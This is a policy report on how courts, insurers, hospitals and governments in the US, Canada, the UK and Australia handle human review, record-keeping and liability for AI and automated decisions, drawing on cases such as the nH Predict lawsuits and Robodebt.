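State laws have a limited reach, however. They generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. CMS proposed additional rules on AI for Medicare Advantage plans in late 2024, but left them out of the final regulation in April 2025.

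The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) trial brings AI review into traditional Medicare, which has seldom required approval before treatment. CMS planned to run it for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. A provider who doesn't ask for approval in advance must undergo a review before Medicare pays.

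Companies in WISeR can use AI to process requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company may earn money when its clinician refuses a nerve stimulator. The clinicians have the ability and authority that the Financial Stability Board wanted for overseers in finance, but their employer's main financial incentive favours refusals. Audits of refused requests would be a better safeguard than the clinicians' licences.

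### The nH Predict lawsuits

The most important court test of these ideas concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* by Potter (2026), who writes a newsletter critical of health insurers. The family and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors.

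nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth described the program's use in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. A coordinator can approve care but can't refuse it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who makes an individual decision without relying on nH Predict.

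If that account is accurate, a physician made every refusal, as the Medicare regulations require. But UnitedHealth also says coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay. The program could therefore influence when a case reaches a physician who can end the patient's coverage, even if the physician never sees the prediction. A patient reviewed on day 17 could lose coverage sooner than one reviewed on day 30. The company says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

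Staff may also have been under pressure to follow the program. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Coordinators would have had almost no room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient, but more if it applied to an average across many patients.

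Potter traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Appealed refusals aren't a random sample, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. The reversals do suggest that the physicians' review let some bad refusals through.

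Most of the patients' claims failed at an early stage because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived in February 2025, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that goes with it. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The patients can therefore sue over whether the company kept that promise, but not directly over whether it followed the Medicare regulations. An insurer that had promised less might have had the whole lawsuit dismissed.

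The US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in an *Order* (2026) dated 9 March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design and use of nH Predict, including whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce its AI review board's documents on the program, and performance and pay records for the staff who made recommendations about care. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The patients' lawyers will learn more about whether staff felt free to disagree from the performance records than they would from the code.

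In the same order, the court cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but the company adopted naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the program, so it is unclear from the figure which of them caused the increase.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made any of the decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth denies the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Three days earlier, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had allowed the company to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence responds to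 the patients' theory of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the claims review they had been promised.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December to seek class certification and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. In September the court told both sides to propose extensions, so a trial could well be delayed until 2028. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. An *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky set a 15 October deadline for the patients' class certification motion in that case, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

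### What hospitals are supposed to do

Hospitals have voluntary guidance on the AI they buy. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. It covers seven areas:

- policies and governance;
- patient privacy and transparency;
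- data security;
- continuing quality monitoring;
- voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety problems;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- staff education and training.

The seven items in the guidance don't include clinician review of each output. A hospital could adopt them all and still leave its doctors to decide how carefully to check the antibiotic program. The guidance concentrates on problems that individual doctors can't see. If the program recommends the wrong dose for patients with poor kidney function, each doctor may meet one such case a year and put it down to bad luck. Monitoring across the hospital could reveal the pattern, and the hospital could warn others through confidential reports.

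The two organisations planned to publish playbooks after the guidance and then offer a voluntary certification. Certification would be separate from accreditation, so a hospital would not need it unless insurers or large purchasers began to ask for it.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health states that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", which is much broader than a doctor approving each result. Patients and clinicians would evaluate a system during its development and use, and people would supervise it at chosen points.

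### Who answers for the mistake?

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. For example, an endocrinologist might judge a lump on a thyroid ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to reassure the patient and document their reasons, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

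When software flags a lump that a doctor is fairly sure is harmless, the legally safest course is still to order the biopsy. An unnecessary biopsy seldom leads to a lawsuit, but a missed cancer easily could if the file contains a computer warning. The doctor then goes along with the software for reasons that have little to do with the patient. This differs from automation bias because the warning hasn't changed the doctor's opinion of the lump.

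Toro-Tobon says that the FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. That claim is too broad. The FDA has authorised an eye test that needs no such approval, and the EU's AI Act requires systems that people can oversee, which needn't mean approving every result. But the criticism fits the independent-review test well. The antibiotic program's maker avoids FDA scrutiny because a doctor can check the recommendation, and if the doctor checks it badly, the doctor is the obvious person for the patient to sue.

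The objection is weaker as an argument against clinician review itself. The endocrinologist had examined the patient and had information that the tool may have lacked. If doctors could not override the tool, every false alarm would lead to a biopsy. Experiments can test how well doctors use that power, and some have found that wrong advice from AI makes doctors less accurate. A hospital can reasonably keep the doctor's review without treating it as proof that the tool is safe.

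The four loops that the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) proposes would divide this responsibility, so the endocrinologist in the thyroid case would not have to understand the algorithm during an appointment. Designers could make the tool show which features of the image led to the flag. A hospital committee could test it on the hospital's own scans before allowing it into the clinic. Someone could then compare its flags with biopsy results every month and withdraw it if too many proved false.

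AMIA also wants labels, like those on drugs, that say when a tool should and shouldn't be used. It asks for people, and not only a second AI system, to review a tool's explanations and documentation. It is most concerned about adaptive systems, which continue to learn from the cases they process. The thyroid tool, for example, might work rather differently in June than it did when a committee approved it in January.

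AMIA considers a clinician's check insufficient, but it also says that people generally see tools with a clinician in the loop as lower risk, and it reserves the strictest regulation for fully autonomous tools. These positions are in some tension, because if clinicians often miss errors, their presence is a poor reason to regulate a tool lightly. Regulators could resolve this by asking makers for evidence of how accurate clinicians are when they use the tool, and regulating it more lightly only if the results are good.

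Better governance doesn't by itself change who pays when a patient is harmed. AMIA leaves liability for policymakers to clarify, but the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and to carry insurance for them. The company behind LumineticsCore has said it does so. WHO has raised the possibility of no-fault funds, which would compensate patients without requiring them to prove who made the mistake.

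Liability is harder to assign for decision-support tools because the doctor and the developer may both have contributed to the error. A hospital can address part of this problem by requiring the supplier, in the purchase contract, to cover losses caused by a defect in the tool. Large hospital groups may be able to insist on such a clause, but a small rural clinic probably can't, and its doctors may also have the least time to check what the software recommends.

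## What must healthcare organisations record?

To tell whether a doctor or a software maker was at fault for a mistake, investigators need to know what the software recommended. But legislators and regulators mostly designed health records rules to show what care a patient received and who saw or changed the patient's data. A hospital can follow those rules without recording what an AI system recommended.

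Suppose an American hospital runs AI software on chest scans. At 9:14 the software marks a 7 mm spot in a patient's right lung as suspicious, gives it a score of 81 out of 100, and drafts a sentence recommending another scan in three months. A radiologist opens the case at 9:40, decides the spot is an old scar, deletes the sentence and signs the report at 9:46. Eighteen months later the patient learns that he has lung cancer, and his lawyer asks for the records.

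### The signed report and the access log

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must keep medical records that support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. The person responsible for an entry must date, time and authenticate it. A radiologist must sign each report, and the hospital must keep reports and images for at least five years.

The lawyer will therefore get the images and a signed report that mentions a scar. These rules don't require the radiologist to mention the flag or explain why they dismissed it. A note that the spot looked the same on a 2021 scan would have been a strong defence, so the radiologist had good reason to write one. But radiologists are unlikely to write one for every false alarm on a busy day.

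The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to have audit controls that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. It doesn't specify which details to record. Organisations must keep required documentation, such as security policies, for six years after they create it or after it was last in effect, whichever is later. The rule sets no period for raw logs, so a cautious hospital keeps those for six years too.

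Certified health records software must meet more exact standards. It must log which user did what to which patient's data, and when, and protect the log from tampering. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to drop these requirements. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a presentation on the proposal, included the alternative of keeping some audit criteria to help identify fraud and abuse. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the final rule, HTI-5, kept the foundational privacy and security requirements.

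In the scan case, the access log would show that the radiologist's account opened the file at 9:40 and signed the report at 9:46. It might not show whether the software's mark was visible on the screen. Access logs work well for catching an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results, because opening the file is the offence. They are less useful here because the radiologist was supposed to open the file.

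In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules, including a written inventory of technology with version numbers. This inventory would help to identify the scan software only if the hospital kept old copies. In November 2026, HHS issued a rule amending HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule. It gives organisations 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients' requests for their records, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). Patients can request records that the hospital uses to make decisions about them. These arguably include an AI flag, but the hospital can provide the flag only if it kept a record of it.

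### Incident reports and hazard logs

The scan software is a medical device because it analyses images. Its maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that the software may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

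This patient's case might never produce a report, because the software was right and the radiologist overruled it. The software could still have contributed to the mistake if 19 of its last 20 flags were false alarms, because the radiologist then had good reason to expect another. The hospital won't find that problem in incident reports, since nobody reports ordinary false alarms. It would have to count all the flags that radiologists dismissed and check which of those patients later turned out to have cancer.

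EU medical device law requires manufacturers to actively look for problems after sale. They must have a post-market surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died. Great Britain introduced similar requirements in June 2025, and the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the EU's device rules that December. A manufacturer could include the dismissal rate in its surveillance plan, but hospitals would have to supply the data.

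England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products, and both are legally required, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. A developer must appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documents, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises NHS suppliers and adopters, warns medical device makers that they must still meet DCB0129 even if they follow the international risk standard, ISO 14971.

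The central document is the hazard log, a list of ways in which the system could harm patients. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. For the scan software, one entry might read:

- **Hazard:** a radiologist dismisses a flag on a real cancer.
- **Possible cause:** too many false alarms.
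- **Effect:** late diagnosis.
- **Control:** a second radiologist reads any scan with a dismissed flag scoring above 80.

A hazard log covers what could happen to patients in general, so it wouldn't include this man's case. But if the hospital were in England, the log could help his lawyer a great deal. The software scored his scan at 81, and the hazard log would show that the hospital had promised a second reading. The access log would show whether a second radiologist opened the file.

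Many hazard logs for AI will presumably name a clinician's check as a control. The software's safety case then depends on clinicians making that check, and the hospital can't know whether they do without records of individual cases. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the official page for DCB0160, gave 11 September 2026 as the consultation's closing date. A revision could usefully require adopters to name the case data that would show whether each human control is working.

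### The US label for predictive tools

Since January 2025, makers of certified American health records software have had to provide a 31-field label for the predictive tools they supply, such as sepsis risk scores. ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the fields, which include the tool's funding source, its intended patients, its known risks and whether it is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management.

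HTI-5 removes the label and the accompanying duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that buy and govern software.

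The commenters have the better argument, since a doctor treating a patient with possible sepsis would not read 31 fields, though a committee deciding whether to buy the tool might. The FDA is also only a partial substitute, because many decision-support tools fall outside its device rules. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 fields into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

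Still, the requirement for a 31-field label had gaps. Developers could mark some fields as unavailable, including those on validation with outside data and on how well the tool worked at the hospital itself. *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that developers also didn't have to fill in labels for tools that their customers had built or bought from someone else. The label had no field for a version number or release date, although ONC did require release and revision dates for "evidence-based" tools, which apply published research or guidelines, for example to warn against giving a drug to patients with poor kidney function.

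ONC made a similar choice about feedback. Certified software had to let doctors record their response to an evidence-based alert. It also had to let the hospital export the alert, the action taken (such as viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding or modifying the recommendation), any comment, the user, the date and the location. This comes close to a decision log, but ONC didn't require it for predictive tools. A hospital could therefore have better data on a simple kidney warning than on a sepsis model whose workings no doctor can follow. ONC also required only that the software offer the feedback feature, so doctors were free not to use it.

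The feedback function appears to remain in place, since Pennic does not list it among the parts that HTI-5 removes. Hospitals that already have it could ask their supplier to extend it to predictive tools.

### What is left of the flagged scan

The lawyer now has several sources to search, and they overlap less than one might expect:

| Record | What it keeps | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
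| Medical record | The images, the signed report, the radiologist's name and the time | The flag, the score and the deleted sentence |
| HIPAA access log | Which accounts opened or changed the file, and when | What the radiologist saw and why they disagreed |
| Decision-support feedback | Responses that doctors entered to evidence-based alerts | Responses to predictive tools |
| Device maker's incident file | Problems that somebody reported | Cases that nobody connected with the software |
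| Hazard log, if the hospital were in England | The general risk and the promised controls | Anything about this patient |

It is easy to lose track of which model version produced a result. American rules generally require stand-alone device software to display its version number at start-up or in a menu, but this shows only the version currently installed. The maker's release history may show when a version came out, but not when the hospital installed it. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has fields for an algorithm's name and version, so a hospital could store both with each result, though the medical record rules described above don't require this.

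The original output can also be lost if the hospital archives the scan without the software's marks. The hospital must keep the images, so someone could run the software on them again. But if only version 4.0 is available, a flag from that version proves little about what the radiologist saw at 9:40. If it flags nothing, the hospital might wrongly conclude that there had never been a flag.

The deleted sentence matters most in this case, because it would show that the radiologist had received a recommendation for another scan and removed it. If the reporting software overwrites the draft when the radiologist signs, the final text looks the same as one the radiologist wrote alone. Ambient scribes create the same problem. When a patient's remark about her father's heart attack is missing from the signed note, only the draft can show whether the software omitted it or the doctor cut it. Confirming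 that she said it would require a recording, which the clinic may have deleted to protect her privacy. Keeping both the draft and the signed version is a reasonable compromise, because the two texts contain far less than the audio.

From August 2028, the AI Act will require automatic logs for such devices. In an EU hospital, these logs might preserve the flag, but not the radiologist's reasons.

### What insurers must write down

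American insurers have to explain a refusal to the patient, which hospitals seldom have to do for a diagnosis. The main rules differ in what they require about the criteria, the clinician and the reasons:

| Rule | Criteria | Reviewing clinician | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for employer health plans | The internal guideline the plan relied on, or a free copy on request | The plan must identify experts it consulted | Specific reasons, plus a clinical explanation or an offer of one |
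| Medicare Advantage regulations | The plan must publish its internal coverage criteria | A suitable professional must review the refusal, but the notice need not name them | Specific reasons |
| California law | A description of the criteria used | The treating doctor gets the name and telephone number of the professional responsible | A clear explanation, including the clinical reasons |

California's simple requirement to give a name and telephone number is useful because the treating doctor can call the person who refused the care and ask what they read. An insurer would also find it harder to hide a physician who signs hundreds of refusals a day, since the same name would keep appearing.

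Under the employer plan rules, a patient whose claim the plan refused can request all relevant documents free of charge, including anything the plan generated while making the decision, even if nobody relied on it. Suppose software predicted that a patient would leave a nursing facility on day 17, and a physician ended her coverage that day. The plan couldn't withhold the prediction simply by saying that the physician had ignored it. But as with the hospital's flag, the right isn't much use if the plan didn't save the prediction.

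Since January 2026, federal rules have also required Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to give a specific reason when they refuse advance approval for care other than drugs. The plans must publish yearly figures on how many requests they approve, refuse and approve after appeal. Those figures combine the work of software and clinicians, so a plan whose physicians correct hundreds of bad recommendations could report the same refusal rate as one whose software made few mistakes.

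Records from WISeR, the trial of AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare, separate the AI's decisions from the clinicians' reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The records also show that CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals.

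Only a clinician can refuse a request in WISeR, so the software may refer any case it can't clearly approve to a clinician, and many of those cases should end in approval. The 58% is therefore not an error rate for the software. CMS could distinguish cautious referrals from bad recommendations if the companies recorded why the software referred each request.

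## When must a public official make the decision?

An official who refuses a benefit is using a power created and limited by statute, whereas a bank that refuses a loan is declining to lend its own money. Public law therefore requires that the right person make the official decision and make it fairly. Most government rules on automated decisions are meant to satisfy both requirements without sending every file to an officer.

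### Who holds the power

Statutes usually give a power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a benefits agency. Under the principle of non-delegation, that person can't hand the judgment to someone else without legal authority. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers conferred by an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

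Courts have never required ministers to read every file. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants can decide in a minister's name. Software isn't a civil servant, so legislatures have often authorised its use expressly. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law treats a program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary. Germany allows fully automated administrative acts only where legislation permits them and the decision involves no discretion.

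Without such authority, an automated letter may have no legal effect. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the office later demanded the interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court ruled against him, holding that there had been no decision to waive the interest because no official had reached that conclusion.

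A related rule forbids officials with discretion from applying a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. If a statute lets an officer waive a late fee for "good reason" and the software has no way to record one, the officer cannot use a power that Parliament gave them.

Procedural fairness concerns how the official decides. The person affected should know the case against them, have a chance to answer it and face an unbiased decision-maker. The 2023 version of Canada's directive notes that the law requires more fairness as a decision becomes more significant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for instance, the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments.

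Neither principle requires a person to make every decision. A legislature can authorise a computer to decide, and for minor matters a later appeal may make the process fair enough. Governments therefore have to work out which decisions need an official from the start.

### Canada's four levels

Canada has the most explicit rules on this. A federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision, or part of one, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when design begins and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75 points.

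The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level, and the level determines the human role:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Human role in the 2023 text | Approval in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, usually reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
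| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Same as Level I | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, can be difficult to reverse | People must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, often irreversible | Same as Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirement for intervention points matters because the final decision can come too late to correct an earlier mistake. If software has labelled a permit application "low credibility", the officer making the final decision may see only a summary based on that label. A check before the labelling would give someone a chance to notice a missing document.

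The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between lower and upper levels but described the human role more fully. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and make the final decision. The draft also required approval from the responsible assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, where the 2023 text required none.

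The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the final amendments as strengthening senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's description of the current questionnaire, dated October 2025, confirms that higher levels still require more human involvement. But the final directive's sections are numbered differently from the draft's, so a department shouldn't assume that the final version kept the draft's wording.

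Questions about the decision and its impact on people are worth at most 60 of the 169 points, or about 36%. A system could therefore get the maximum score for harm to rights, health and income and still fall in Level II, where software may decide alone, if it scored nothing elsewhere. Real systems nearly always score something elsewhere, because most use personal data. But even a system with all 60 points needs roughly 26 more, from questions about matters such as data sources and IT, before the directive requires a human decision.

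The deduction can also remove the requirement that a person make the decision. A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. With good enough mitigation answers, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. Older versions of the questionnaire awarded mitigation points for letting people override the system, so allowing overrides could help a department avoid the requirement.

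The directive also has gaps in coverage. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless the department significantly modifies them. Pilots are covered if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, according to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope.

### One benefit decision, scored

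Employment Insurance pays Canadians who lose their jobs. When an employer sends in a new record of someone's earnings, Employment and Social Development Canada may have to recalculate the claim, and may find that it paid the person too much, too little or the right amount. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the background to a plan to automate part of this work. About 300,000 recalculations have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

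The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation of an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the files with no predicted change and send officers the ones most likely to matter. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the project scored as follows:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient | 2 |
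| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system only partly automates the decision | 2 |
| Effects are reversible and probably brief | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, dignity, health, economic interests or the environment | 5 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
| It combines several data sources and connects to other IT systems | 8 |
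| Security classification, and who controls and collected the data | 4 |
| Total | 30 |

A score of 30 put the project in Level I, so no person had to make the decision. The department answered no to the questions about vulnerable clients and very high stakes, so it gained no points for either. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points.

The department answered these questions about its own project, and some of the answers are debatable. It described the automation as partial because the system supports an officer. That is true of the files that reach an officer, but the project was meant to close the others. The department also reported that the model identified claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If that means nine in ten closed files needed no change, closing 100,000 files would leave 10,000 mistakes. Some claimants would keep money they weren't entitled to, and others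 would never receive money they were owed.

The department acknowledged the second group as its worst case. It planned random manual checks of claims with no predicted change, and an officer would do the recalculation if a client asked about the file. These safeguards are reasonable, but a claimant who doesn't know that a recalculation was pending has little reason to ask. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added a relevant question about how serious it could be if the system wrongly includes or overlooks someone.

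The same department set a different rule when it automated applications for social insurance numbers, which people need to work in Canada. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) states that the system will not reject an application and that an agent will review any potential rejection. American health insurance laws make a similar distinction between approving and refusing care. Under Canada's directive, however, whether a human must make the decision depends on the system's level, not on whether the outcome favours the person.

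### High-impact AI in Washington

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo numbered M-25-21, regulates the US federal government's own use of AI. It replaced a Biden administration memo in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, including independent regulators, but doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

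The memo's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*). Examples include systems that affect civil rights, health and safety, or access to government programmes. AI can be high-impact under the memo whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid these duties just by adding a reviewer. But it can still argue that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A score that determines who loses a benefit clearly qualifies as one, but a score that is one of six items on a caseworker's screen might not.

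*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

1. test the system before using it;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
4. train and assess the people who use it;
5. provide additional human oversight, intervention and accountability;
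6. offer consistent remedies or appeals;
7. consult users and the public, and use their feedback.

The fifth practice doesn't require an official to make the final decision. An agency could comply by having staff monitor the system and step in when necessary, provided that this suits the risk. Under the sixth, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, agencies should give people harmed by a high-impact decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, without unnecessary paperwork. Even a system with very high impact in Canadian terms could therefore operate like a Level I system, as long as its oversight was adequate and the appeal worked.

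An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices. Langevin reports that waivers are allowed when compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to the agency's critical operations. The second ground is broad, since an agency with a large backlog could describe almost any human check as an impediment. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must publish waivers with a justification, which is the main safeguard.

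Small pilots are also exempt from the full list of practices if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where it can. Canada includes pilots that affect real clients, which is safer because losing a benefit in a pilot harms a person as much as losing it after full rollout.

Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, which gave them until 3 April 2026. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it until it does. Langevin compared four agencies' compliance plans three weeks before that deadline:

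| Agency | Waivers, according to its plan | State of its process |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Undisclosed | Written risk assessment for each waiver, reviewed every year |
| General Services Administration | Undisclosed | A safety team reviews possible high-impact uses, and the chief AI officer and a board consider waivers |
| Labor | None expected | An impact assessment form, but no separate waiver process |
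| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | None expected | Waiver policy and governance procedures still in development |

These plans describe what the agencies intended to do and don't show whether any reviewer has since changed a decision. They do show that the smallest of the four agencies, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was the least prepared. Langevin expects such differences to persist because the memo lets each agency design its own procedures, and some have far fewer qualified staff than others. As precedent, she cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

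### The UK's Playbook

The UK has no equivalent of Canada's levels. The Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) sets out ten principles for departments and other public bodies. The fourth calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Under it, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and teams should monitor a system's behaviour and have a plan for stepping in. The Playbook also advises against leaving significant decisions, such as those about someone's health or safety, to generative AI alone.

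A department has to decide for itself what counts as high-risk and which stages are the right ones. The Playbook is guidance, so a claimant can't sue a department merely for ignoring it. The binding limits come from ordinary public law, the statute that grants each power, and data protection law, which now allows most automated decisions if the person affected can challenge them.

Courts applying public law can correct problems that a human check would miss. Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, uses software to count a claimant's earnings in each monthly assessment period. Some people whose payday fell near the end of the period received two salaries in one period and none in the next whenever a weekend moved the date. Their benefit varied from month to month, and some lost hundreds of pounds a year. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *Johnson* that the government had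 acted irrationally by refusing to fix this. An officer who checked each calculation would have found that the software had followed the regulations exactly as the department understood them.

### What Robodebt got wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-known failure of automation in welfare. The government wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits, so its software compared recipients' reported fortnightly earnings with annual income data from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year.

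Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and would calculate a debt for benefits she had been entitled to.

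The department sent her a letter and expected her to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Before the scheme, officials did more to check such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that average income was not a sufficient basis for her debt. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

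Having an official make each decision would not have been enough to prevent the debts. Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions, and the debts were unlawful because the evidence didn't support them. In an early stage of the scheme, staff applied income averaging by hand. A conscientious officer who followed the instructions to average income would have produced the same unlawful debt more slowly. The officer could have prevented it if they had the time and authority to telephone the employer.

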